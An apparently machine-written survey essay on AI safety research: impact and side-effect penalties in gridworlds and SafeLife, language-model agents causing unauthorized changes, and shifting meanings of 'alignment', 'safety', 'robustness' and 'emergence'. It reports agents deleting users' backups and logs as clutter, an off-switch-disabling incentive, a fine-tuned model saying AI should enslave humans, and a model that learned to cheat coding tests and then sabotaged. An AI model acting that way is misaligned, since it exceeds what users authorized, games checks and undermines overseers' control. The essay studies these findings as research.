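An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the right one. For example, breaking an expensive machine interferes with almost any use of a factory, including the one the designers should have specified. In small gridworlds, preserving the ability to optimize as few as five random reward functions was enough to prevent side effects.

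Setting the weight λ too high stops the agent from finishing its task. When the agent reaches its goal, the episode ends and it can no longer earn auxiliary rewards, so the fraction in the formula is 1. A goal worth 1 point then yields 1 − λ, which is negative if λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues used 0.67.

Relative reachability is roughly a special case of attainable utility preservation, with one auxiliary reward for reaching each state and a penalty only for losses. Turner and colleagues also penalize gains, to discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch gains options and loses none, so a penalty only for losses would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues argue that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements people would welcome.

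Attainable utility preservation gave the best outcome in all five gridworlds, relative reachability in three and ordinary reinforcement learning in two. These results are weak evidence about which measure is better, because Turner and colleagues attribute the difference to the baseline and to the penalty for gains. They expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if both were changed.

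### Undoing and asking

Side-effect researchers took one of their main ideas, reversibility, from safe exploration. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel (2012) let an agent explore only where it could return to its initial state with at least a probability the user chose. As García and Fernández explain, this rules out crashing a helicopter without anyone having to specify a penalty for crashes. Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) trained a second policy to return the agent to its usual starting states, and used that policy to block actions the agent probably couldn't undo.

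Both methods work without a full list of harms, so the boundary between the two fields is less sharp than their definitions suggest. Krakovna and colleagues tested a penalty based on the same idea, the difficulty of returning to the baseline state. This penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because both are irreversible. In one gridworld, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either to the side or into a corner from which it could never recover the box. Neither push could be undone exactly, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. Both pushes therefore received the same penalty, so the agent took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner. Relative reachability avoided this because a box in a corner makes many more states unreachable.

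A strict constraint also forbids too much. An agent that must always be able to restore the starting state can't make an omelette, even when its user wants one, because it can't undo breaking the eggs. With a penalty instead, the agent can make the omelette if the reward exceeds the penalty for breaking them.

An agent can also ask which changes are allowed. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh (2018) considered an agent that knows it may change some features of its surroundings but is unsure about others. A household robot might know that it may open doors but not whether it may move the carpet. The researchers worked out which questions would most reduce the agent's worst-case regret, so that it doesn't have to ask about everything. Singh had also co-written the work on rewards that deliberately differ from a designer's goal.

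Sandhya Saisubramanian, Shlomo Zilberstein and Ece Kamar reviewed research on side effects across both communities, and attributed them to agents' incomplete models of their surroundings. In a separate paper, they let an agent learn about side effects from feedback and then minimize them, while keeping its performance on the main task within an allowed "slack" of the best possible. This reverses a constrained decision process by limiting lost reward instead of cost. With a slack of 3 points, the delivery robot would also take the short route on a quarter of its trips.

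### Safety Gym and SafeLife

Both fields gained larger test environments in late 2019. OpenAI released Safety Gym, whose authors included Joshua Achiam, who had developed CPO, and Dario Amodei. It has 18 standard environments, combining three simulated robots with three tasks at two levels of difficulty. The robots incur a cost for touching hazards, and the benchmark experiments limited this cost to 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Lagrangian methods mostly kept to the limit, while CPO exceeded it in nearly every environment. This reversed the ranking in Achiam and colleagues' 2017 experiments, so CPO's earlier advantage evidently depended on the tasks or the implementation.

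*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents an environment based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns 1 point for each unwanted red cell it removes and 3 for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area. Nearby green patterns are worth nothing and break easily. For example, three living cells in a row switch between horizontal and vertical forever, but if the agent removes the middle one and moves on, the other two die. Random patterns from a "spawner" grow back after a disturbance, so a careful agent should walk through those rather than the green ones.

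To measure side effects, SafeLife lets the board run for another 1,000 steps after the episode and compares the average position of the green cells with their average position in a run where the agent did nothing. Moving a cell one square counts as 0.20, moving it five squares as 0.76, and destroying it as 1. Each level type has 100 fixed test levels on a 26 × 26 grid.

The benchmarks Safety Gym and SafeLife reflect the difference between the fields. In Safety Gym, the agent receives the cost during training. SafeLife tests whether the agent avoids damage that nobody told it to avoid, so training it with a penalty aimed at green cells would be cheating. Wainwright and Eckersley found that ordinary agents did their tasks but caused large side effects, and that a simple impact penalty helped only in limited cases.

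Later work on SafeLife made some progress. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied attainable utility preservation using a single random auxiliary reward and avoided many side effects with a modest loss in task performance. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trained a separate "safety agent" from a side-effect signal that SafeLife can provide during training, so that it could guide agents on other tasks. SARL is closer to safe reinforcement learning because the environment supplies the signal.

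*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewarded agents for preserving their ability to do possible later tasks. This reward alone could lead an agent to take sushi from a person about to eat it, so that later tasks involving the sushi stayed possible. To prevent this, the paper excluded tasks that would have become impossible without the agent's interference.

None of this is rediscovery. Amodei and colleagues cite García and Fernández's survey and call safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. Achiam and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* in return, though only for safe exploration. Turner and colleagues cite Altman's book and explain why their problem differs from his, and Krakovna and colleagues discuss Moldovan and Abbeel's work and Eysenbach's at length. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) cites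 the survey, Safety Gym, Zhang's work and Saisubramanian's.

The constrained approach remained the larger of the two. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh mapped the vocabulary of AI safety papers, safe reinforcement learning formed one of four clusters, with terms about control, constraints and uncertainty. Researchers are still extending CPO. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) is named after an inequality that uses a quantity's variance to bound the chance that it far exceeds its average. A limit on average cost does not account for this kind of risk.

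*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) continues the work on impact measures by generalizing attainable utility preservation to other scoring functions. Its method adjusts λ while the agent runs, much as Lagrangian methods adjust their multipliers, and provides a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Someone still has to define which outcomes are undesirable.

### Agents with access to email and files

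Language-model agents have made side effects a practical problem. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change that the user had not authorized, such as writing to the wrong record or contacting the wrong person. This also happened in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests led to violations most often, in 38.8% of runs, compared with an average of 8.4% for the other kinds of trap.

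The benchmark's term for these changes is "collateral damage". This overlaps with "side effect" in the older sense, but it depends on whether a change was authorized, not on how large its impact is. An agent can delete a thousand messages without violation if the user asked for it, but sending one message to the wrong colleague is a violation, even though an impact measure might hardly register it. The benchmark's scoring also resembles the cost functions of safe reinforcement learning, because someone had to specify for each task what the agent was allowed to do.

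Nobody can write such a specification for every request in ordinary use. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) searched for harmless requests whose wording leads computer-using agents to do damage. In 100 cases (22.9%), the wording asked for a clean or tidy result, and agents treated source files, backups and logs as clutter to delete. As with the vase in Amodei and colleagues' example, the user never mentioned these files but would certainly have wanted to keep them.

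Checking reversibility and asking the user have both returned as remedies. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a system called POLAR that blocks actions which are hard to reverse. The paper also discusses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software, which lets a developer label a tool "read-only" or "destructive". The labels are only advisory, and the tool's developer decides what counts as destructive. Asking has proved harder to teach. On new tasks where it was unclear which contact the user meant, none of the trained versions of the paper's agents learned to ask.

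## One word with several meanings: alignment, safety, robustness and emergence

Safety Gym and SafeLife both measure safety, but a good result on one is weak evidence about the other, because only Safety Gym gives the agent a cost signal for each harm during training. "Safety" has several more meanings outside reinforcement learning, and "alignment", "robustness" and "emergence" have several meanings too. Each of the four is a jingle, a single word used for different things, like "mechanistic" in interpretability research.

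### Alignment

In 1993 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM published a statistical account of translation that used "alignment" to mean a list of links between the words of a sentence and the words of its translation. Language researchers still use the word this way. For "I do not smoke" and "Je ne fume pas", the links join "I" to "Je", "smoke" to "fume", and "not" to both "ne" and "pas".

Researchers who compare representations use "alignment" to mean a resemblance between two systems' internal states. For example, if people judge a dog to be more like a wolf than like a car, a network is aligned with them in this sense when its vectors for the three lie at matching distances. Two systems can be aligned in this way and still have conflicting goals, as when a con artist sees the world much as his victims do.

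The LessWrong post *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces the AI safety community's use of "alignment" to a November 2014 essay in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem". Eliezer Yudkowsky adopted the word in 2015 and Paul Christiano in 2016, and the Alignment Forum took its name in 2018.

Christiano and Yudkowsky have defined "alignment" differently. In a comment on *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, Christiano defines it as building AI systems "that are trying to do what their operators want them to do". Yudkowsky has used it for all research relevant to getting good outcomes from sufficiently advanced AI. Christiano calls that "an absolutely terrible definition", because practically anything might count.

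Mainstream researchers took up the word "alignment" after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. David Krueger, who worked on the CoinRun paper, describes the change in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*. GPT-3 could translate "apple" into French if the prompt first listed other fruits with their translations, but it did not follow instructions. Further training made it use that ability on request. According to Krueger, "alignment" then came to mean getting language models to do what people want. He distinguishes this from getting them to *want* to do it, since a model may want to do something without knowing how.

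OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned on human feedback, uses the newer meaning. It notes that language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and concludes that "these models are not aligned with their users". Some untruthful answers are surely due to ignorance, which Christiano's definition doesn't count as misalignment. He would call it a gain in capability if training taught GPT to understand instructions better, and alignment if GPT already understood them and learned to follow them. *Scopes of Alignment* (Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) instead makes competence, including knowledge and skills, one of three dimensions of alignment. A model that tries hard to translate a contract and gets it wrong may be aligned by Christiano's definition but not by this one.

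Krueger thinks the word "alignment" was invented for the technical core of preventing an AI catastrophe and lost that meaning when it became popular. Christiano denies that it ever had that narrower meaning. He says the early definitions, such as a system that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", were all broader than not killing everyone, and he blames the community for defining its terms badly. Another commenter replied that discussions of alignment on LessWrong had usually been about existential risk. Both can be right, because the people who wrote the broad definitions mostly had catastrophe in mind.

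Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, sort current uses of "alignment" into three ideals: doing the task the developers intended, not making harmful social trends worse, and not seizing control from people. They argue that progress on one can set back another. They give the convincing example of a recommender that maximizes clicks, as its designers intended, but polarizes its users. It meets the first ideal and fails the second. Their other main example is that a model that makes fewer things up may also be better at scheming against its overseers, but this is still a conjecture, and they list it among the questions that need an experiment.

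The EU AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", but Jha and colleagues observe that its discussion of audits doesn't distinguish between the different ideals that "alignment" can refer to. An auditor could therefore test a model for demographic bias when the worry was that it might copy itself to other computers, or the reverse.

"Misalignment" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a departure from a target specified in advance, or it can mean bad results. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines an AI system that invented the transformer in 2000, just as its developers wanted. If transformers later severely harmed society, the system would be misaligned in retrospect under the second meaning, and no test in 2000 could have detected the misalignment.

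Krueger's main worry is false assurance. He writes that when a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to the company, and that whether anyone can verify the alignment is a separate and possibly harder problem. He lists several other confusions, such as treating a tool's good behaviour as evidence about an agent with wide powers, and notes that all of them make the situation look better than it is.

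### Safety

In safety engineering, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm, where risk combines a harm's likelihood and severity. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace this definition to at least 1976 and find it in industrial standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. The harms are to human health, property and the environment. Some risk always remains, so calling a system safe involves judging how much is acceptable for a particular use.

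Online companies use "safety" in a different sense in the phrase "trust and safety". eBay used the phrase in 1999 for its measures against fraud, and social networks later applied it to the teams that remove harassment, pornography and spam. A company that advertises a "safety filter" for a chatbot usually means safety in this sense.

People who worry about catastrophe use "safe" in another way. *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls some existing AI systems "safe" because they cannot destroy the world. By that standard, a driverless car that hits pedestrians is safe. Content filters apply a different standard, under which the car also passes but a chatbot that writes an explicit love scene fails, although it injures nobody.

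Krueger's *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* describes how these meanings became mixed. In his view, researchers worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 partly to gain legitimacy, by including problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This succeeded but diluted the term, and some of them began to say "AI existential safety" instead. By 2021 "alignment" was the more popular name for work on preventing catastrophe. Since then the two words have nearly swapped meanings. A researcher recently told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

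Mixing these meanings has also caused political problems. Krueger writes that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry conflate AI safety with "wokeness", and use this to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. Early safety work on language models had made racial and gender bias a major target, which made the conflation easier. He isn't sure how well the tactic has worked, but says it led to some rebranding as "AI security". Britain's AI Safety Institute, where he had been a research director, is now called the AI Security Institute.

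Fearnley and Habli explain the spread of meanings as "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. Vertical creep extends a concept to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case. In the 1970s psychologists used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by a stronger child. The term later came to include unrepeated acts (vertical) and the conduct of adults at work (horizontal). Fearnley and Habli argue that the concept of AI safety has widened vertically, from injury and trauma to users' emotional wellbeing, and horizontally, to systemic injustice and existential risk.

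Fearnley and Habli's account of creep fits systemic injustice well. The discussion paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, for example, counted bias and labour market disruption among the harms to consider when assessing safety. The account fits existential risk less well, because they measure creep from the safety engineers' definition. According to Krueger, the people who popularized "AI safety" had extinction in mind from the start and widened the term towards ordinary engineering. If he is right, two communities with separate concerns came to share a word without either stretching its own concept to reach the other's. The same may be true of benchmarks that count offensive language and sexual content as safety failures. Fearnley and Habli present these as vertical creep, but the categories resemble rules that trust-and-safety teams already enforced.

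Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, want to keep the term "AI safety" broad. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. It excludes research with other aims, such as work on the legitimacy of those who hold power over AI, or on new forms of political representation that AI might make possible.

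They compare this with two narrower definitions of AI safety. Restricting the field to future catastrophes would exclude much of what people already call AI safety, since most technical work uses existing models and has no special link to catastrophe. Restricting it to safety engineering would exclude philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents tend to seek power, as well as many proposals for regulation.

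Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that the broad reading would reduce harm. They imagine three research communities, one for each reading, and expect the broad one to do best because it funds each project on its merits. That is close to true by stipulation, since a community that always funds the best projects will do better than one that rules some of them out. They offer little evidence that a broader name would make real funders choose on merit. Their argument from what the field already does is stronger.

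### Robustness

Statisticians used the word "robust" before machine learning researchers did. George Box applied it in 1953 to tests that still work when their assumptions are somewhat wrong, and Peter Huber's 1964 paper on estimating an average began the modern theory of methods that resist outliers. For example, the mean of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 88 is 20, but the median is 3 and would still be 3 if the last number were a million.

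In machine learning the trouble more often lies in the inputs a model meets after training. Since Christian Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, many researchers have used "robustness" for resistance to tiny changes that an attacker chooses. They try to keep this quantity small:

E_P[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ)]

Here δ is the attacker's change to an input x, ε is the largest change allowed, and P is the training distribution. Other researchers mean that a model still works under distribution shift. If the new inputs come from Q, they care about

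E_Q[loss(x)]

The first is a worst case close to each familiar input, and the second is an average over unfamiliar ones.

A model can do well on either and fail the other. For example, suppose two classifiers distinguish wolves from dogs. One looks only at the background, which is 1 for snow and −1 for grass. In training, every wolf stood on snow and every dog on grass. The other ignores the background and adds up 1,000 faint cues in the animal's fur. Each cue averages 0.05 for wolves and −0.05 for dogs, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.5. For a wolf, the sum averages 50 with a standard deviation of about 16, so its sign is almost always right. An attacker may change any of these numbers by up to 0.1.

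| Test | Background classifier | Fur classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New photographs like those in training | 100% | 99.9% |
| The same photographs after an attack | 100% | 0.1% |
| Wolves on grass and dogs on snow | 0% | 99.9% |

The attacker can lower the background's value from 1 to 0.9, which doesn't change the classification. Lowering all 1,000 fur cues by 0.1 reduces their sum by 100, so its average falls from 50 to −50. The fur classifier adapts a 2018 example by Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues. A paper could truthfully call either classifier "robust". Neither result shows whether the training method would cope with outliers, such as a few mislabelled photographs.

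Even careful writers mix these meanings. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define adversarial robustness as resilience to "perturbations intended to yield unwanted outputs", but they cite as an example a 2019 paper by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich that introduced a test with fog, blur, noise and other common corruptions. These corruptions are not intended to yield unwanted outputs, and the paper's abstract says they are not worst-case adversarial changes.

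### Emergence

The physicist Philip Anderson argued in his 1972 essay *More Is Different* that large collections of particles have properties that require their own laws and concepts. A single water molecule, for instance, is neither frozen nor liquid.

Safety scientists use "emergence" in much this sense. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) call a property emergent if it is simple to describe for the whole system but needlessly complicated to describe in terms of the parts. They consider safety emergent because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. When Boeing added a new subsystem to the 737 MAX-8, it told regulators that the subsystem's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

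A model's scores on tests of alignment or robustness also describe only one component of a system. Kroll and colleagues consider them necessary but not enough to establish safety. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, likewise holds that engineers can only design safety into whole systems, including the people and organizations involved, and that much AI safety work mistakes a model's reliability for safety. This is a good objection to calling a model "safe" without saying where and how people will use it, but it doesn't show that the model's own properties are minor. Some flaws can make a model dangerous in almost any setting, just as a car without brakes is dangerous on almost any road.

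In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, gave "emergent" a different meaning in research on language models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved steeply.

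Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create the jump. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of a correct answer is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
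| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two metrics, one of which was this kind of exact match.

Their argument is mainly about prediction. A model that gets 80% of the digits right is of little use to someone who needs a correct sum, so the jump is real for that person, but someone who had measured accuracy on single digits could have predicted it. The argument is also unlikely to explain every case, since Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that some abilities still appear abruptly when researchers use smooth metrics.

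The public picked up another meaning of "emergent". In 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* described "emergent properties" in AI and said that a Google program had adapted to Bengali without any training in the language. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that the training data for PaLM, a Google language model, included Bengali. The language made up only 0.026% of the 780 billion tokens, but that is about 200 million tokens. Wei and colleagues use "emergent" for abilities that are absent from smaller models, whereas the programme used it for abilities that had not been taught.

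The term "emergent misalignment" is newer still. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. In a control experiment, the user asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, and the misalignment almost disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. In a related case, Anthropic found sabotage by a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests.

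"Emergent" here refers to surprising breadth, since training on one narrow task changed behaviour on many others. The study compares versions of one model, so it involves neither a sudden change as models get larger nor an interaction between the parts of a larger system. Schaeffer and colleagues' objection doesn't apply. Betley and colleagues did use a cut-off, counting an answer as misaligned if another model scored it below 30 out of 100. A different cut-off would change the 20% figure but probably wouldn't remove the contrast with the control, which was scored the same way.

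### Why one word can be worse than two

A search for one name misses relevant work when two communities use different names for the same idea. If they use the same name for different ideas, the search returns the wrong literature, and nothing in the results shows the mistake.

An engineer who wants a camera system to keep working in fog might search for "robustness" and find adversarial training, in which a model is trained on images altered to fool it. But Dong Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial training helped image classifiers with some kinds of noise and made them worse in fog and at low contrast.

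Shared words also distort counts of papers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 2025 review had "robust" among its search words, which may be one reason noise and outliers formed its largest group. Roytburg and Miller had a language model check their keyword matches, but they still placed each paper on a scale from ethics to safety by the share of its keywords that came from the safety list. A paper that discussed an ethical problem in the safety community's vocabulary would therefore count partly or wholly as safety.

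Budgets have the same weakness. A company that reports how much it spends on alignment could be paying for better instruction-following, research on deceptive models, or both, and an outsider can't tell which from the total. *The problem with the word alignment* lists six problems, each of which some people concerned with AI risk call "the alignment problem". They include making an AI system's reasoning intelligible and preserving human agency. A funder could support any of them and sincerely report progress on alignment.

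Fields that share a vocabulary don't necessarily engage with each other's work, either. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model grade 3,536 papers from AI safety and AI ethics, two fields that both cover harm, transparency and governance. The model classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged from the other field and only 59 papers as serious attempts to connect the two. The 95.4% figure overstates the hostility between the fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but they count any paper that never mentions the other field, and many technical papers have no reason to mention it.

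There is still a good case for broad terms. Some harms with different names have the same cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the training text. If one team works on "ethics" and another on "safety", each may build its own filter for the same data. Fearnley and Habli add that a wide concept of safety prompts engineers to look for harms that the old checklists left out. It can also make safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use) more explicit, because their writers have to say which harms they mean.

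That last benefit depends on people saying which harms they mean. Jha and colleagues recommend that anyone who writes about alignment name both the thing to align and the standard it should meet. Similarly, Christiano is willing to use "safety" for reducing any negative impact of AI, but keeps "AI existential safety" for the risk of existential catastrophe. A word or two, such as "adversarial" or "to outliers", can also specify which kind of robustness is meant.

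## How separate vocabularies arise and how earlier work can be found

A search for a newly coined term returns only papers that use it, so it misses older work on the same idea under a different name. Habits in both communities also make that work harder to find.

### A new purpose suggests a new name

People often name a thing after what they want it for. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) gives an example. Language researchers have long used programs that score the quality of machine-written translations and summaries. They called such a program an evaluation metric because they wanted to compare systems. Researchers who trained language models by reinforcement learning also needed a program that scores text, but they wanted its scores as a training signal and called it a reward model.

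Research on reinforcement learning for text generation was once close to research on learning rewards from human feedback. Around 2016, researchers trained translation systems using evaluation metrics as the reward. But learning a reward from human feedback began with games and robots in 2017 and reached language models separately. According to Gehrmann, the 2022 InstructGPT paper cites none of the earlier research on reinforcement learning for text generation.

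Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and checked what they cited. Fewer than 10% of citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to similar papers. The method is rough because it assigns cited papers to fields by looking for words such as "metric" or "reward" in their titles or abstracts. But a count by conference also showed that reward-model papers mostly cite machine learning venues and cite few language venues.

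One benchmark for reward models tests whether they can tell which of two translations people rated higher. Its developers concluded that the hard cases called for more sophisticated methods, but the older field of machine translation already had a metric that did well on some of them. Gehrmann tried CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, and it scored 86% on hard translations from English into Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English.

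### Two people rarely choose the same word

People with the same purpose often use different names for the same thing. Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987), in *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, asked people to name objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A system that recognizes only one word for each object would therefore fail 80 to 90% of the time.

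Suppose that 30% of authors use one name for an idea, 20% use another, and five more names have 10% each. Two random authors use the same name with probability

0.3² + 0.2² + 5 × 0.1² = 0.18

A search for the most popular name finds 30% of the papers, and a search for the three most popular names finds 60%. Furnas and colleagues recommended giving each object many aliases. In a passage Durusau quotes on a blog about naming, they report that this raised success rates three- to fivefold.

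Scientists agree on words more often than strangers do because they read each other's papers, but this helps only within a group that reads the same papers. Some fields never settle on a vocabulary. *A cross-sectional study of the number and frequency of terms* examined health journals from 2006 for articles on "knowledge translation", the process of getting research findings into medical practice. Fewer than half of the known terms for the subject appeared in those articles, and only a few were more common there than in articles on other subjects.

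### Literatures that never cite each other

The information scientist Don Swanson showed that published knowledge can go unnoticed because it is split between two literatures. *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected* (Swanson, 1987) compared 25 articles on how dietary fish oil changes the blood with 34 articles on how similar changes might help people with Raynaud's disease, in which cold cuts off circulation to the fingers. Together the articles implied that fish oil might help these patients, but nobody had proposed this in print, and citations did not connect the two groups. In a later letter, Swanson reported that a controlled trial with 32 patients had supported the idea.

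Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, attribute missed connections between fields to specialization. As science grows, specialties split, and the number of possible connections rises much faster than the number of specialties. 100 specialties form 4,950 pairs, while 200 form 19,900. They note that a missing connection in print doesn't prove that nobody had thought of it.

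Swanson's two literatures contained different parts of one argument, whereas literatures with parallel vocabularies describe the same idea in different terms. In both cases, a reader of one literature has no citation leading to the other and doesn't know which terms to search for.

Specialized words may also put readers off. Martínez and Mammola (2021), in *Specialized terminology reduces the number of citations of scientific papers*, studied 21,486 articles on cave research and found that those with more jargon in the title and abstract had fewer citations. According to The New York Times' *Are You Confused by Scientific Jargon?* (2021), none of the papers with more than 450 citations had jargon in the title. The study's title claims that jargon reduces citations, but a correlation can't show this, because a paper on an obscure subject may need more jargon and interest fewer people anyway.

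*Words as Gatekeepers* (Lucy, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) measured jargon in 12 million abstracts from about 300 subfields. It counted both rare technical words and common words with a special meaning in one field, such as "bias", which can mean a voltage, a prejudice or a statistical error. Jargon was associated with more citations in some fields and fewer in others. But it was almost always associated with less impact outside a paper's own field, and so with less of the cross-field reading that would connect two vocabularies.

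### Why safety research stayed on forums

Much safety research appeared on forums that the main citation databases don't index. Krueger (2023), in *Publish or perish*, described asking people outside academia why they didn't submit their work to machine learning conferences. They gave three reasons:

- They were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to.
- They didn't know how to write machine learning papers.
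- They were too busy, and nobody wanted to do it.

Krueger calls this a "stylized recounting" of a few conversations, so it is weak evidence of how common each reason was. He also suggested, in what he admitted was a cynical view, that not publishing protects researchers from competition. Several commenters disagreed, and one offered the more plausible explanation that writing academic papers is boring, so people exaggerate its drawbacks.

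The best argument in the discussion against publishing was that it takes time from research. One commenter thought that aiming for conferences could halve some people's useful work. Another replied that most of the benefit of a publication goes to others, so people who consider only their own interests will publish too little. The same commenter warned that forum authors can easily believe they are making progress on work that reviewers would quickly reject as a duplicate. Peer review can therefore help authors find older names for their ideas, though the reviewers of Tai's formula for the area under a curve didn't recognize it as the trapezoidal rule.

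People who expect powerful AI soon have a further reason not to write papers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organization Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that someone who expects a takeoff within two years may feel there is no time to write.

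Hurry also affects how much earlier work people read. Newcomers to interpretability who follow the advice to start projects first, and who use a guide that begins in 2021 or 2022, may never reach the older papers. Saving time is a better reason to skip the write-up than to skip the literature search, which may take only an afternoon.

### Doubts and short memories in the mainstream

Mainstream researchers had their own reasons for not reading the forums. A commenter on Krueger's post had shown forum articles to people in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed there was a reason for that. Others found too little code or mathematics to judge whether the article was right. In the Transformer article, the language researcher Naomi Saphra compares academics' distrust of the safety community to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion.

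Some of this distrust is reasonable, since anyone can post on LessWrong. But a reader who ignores forums altogether will miss good ideas that appeared there first, such as the keys-and-chests environment and the problem of obfuscated arguments in debate.

Mainstream papers also cite fairly recent work. *Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) found that cited works were on average 9.4 years old in language processing and 9.6 in machine learning, compared with 11.5 in mathematics and 14.9 in history. Citations to works more than ten years old had fallen from their peak by 12.8% in language processing and 5.5% in machine learning.

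Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, found a steeper change among preprints. In machine learning, the average age of cited works fell from 10.9 years in 2013 to 7.6 in 2022. In research on partial differential equations, it rose from 14.9 to 17.2.

Nguyen and Eger attribute the fall in citation age to the speed at which AI research produces new papers. Wahle and colleagues reply that citation age still declines after they adjust for V, the number of papers a field publishes in a year, by dividing the age by log(V + 1). This adjustment can't show who is right, because in a growing field the adjusted figure falls even if citation age stays the same. If a field grows from 1,000 to 10,000 papers a year and the average age stays at 10 years, the adjusted figure drops from 1.45 to 1.09.

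A simple model supports Nguyen and Eger. If a field's yearly output doubles every T years and authors cite at random from everything the field has published, the average age of a citation is T/ln 2, or about 1.44T. That is 10.1 years if output doubles every seven years and 2.9 years if it doubles every two. In Nguyen and Eger's data, machine learning preprints grew about 20-fold in nine years, doubling roughly every two years. An average citation age of 7.6 years is therefore higher than random choice would give, although the comparison is crude because these papers also cite other fields.

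So authors may not be neglecting older work relative to how much of it exists. Either way, reference lists contain a smaller share of old papers, which makes it harder to find predecessors through them.

Influential papers may have made this worse. *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), a study of 71,500 language-processing papers, observes that many of the most cited papers of the past decade cite work from a narrow range of years, and suggests that other papers have followed their example. Funding may also matter a little. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that industry-funded papers at ten AI conferences cite newer work than unfunded papers. They also cite other industry-funded papers more often, but the difference is only about 2%.

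### Who cited whom

The table lists the citations for each pair of ideas in the preceding sections.

| Safety idea and older or parallel idea | Citations in the main safety work | Later contact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning | Langosco and colleagues cite Geirhos and D'Amour; Shah and colleagues cite only D'Amour | Steinmann's 2024 survey of shortcuts cites Langosco |
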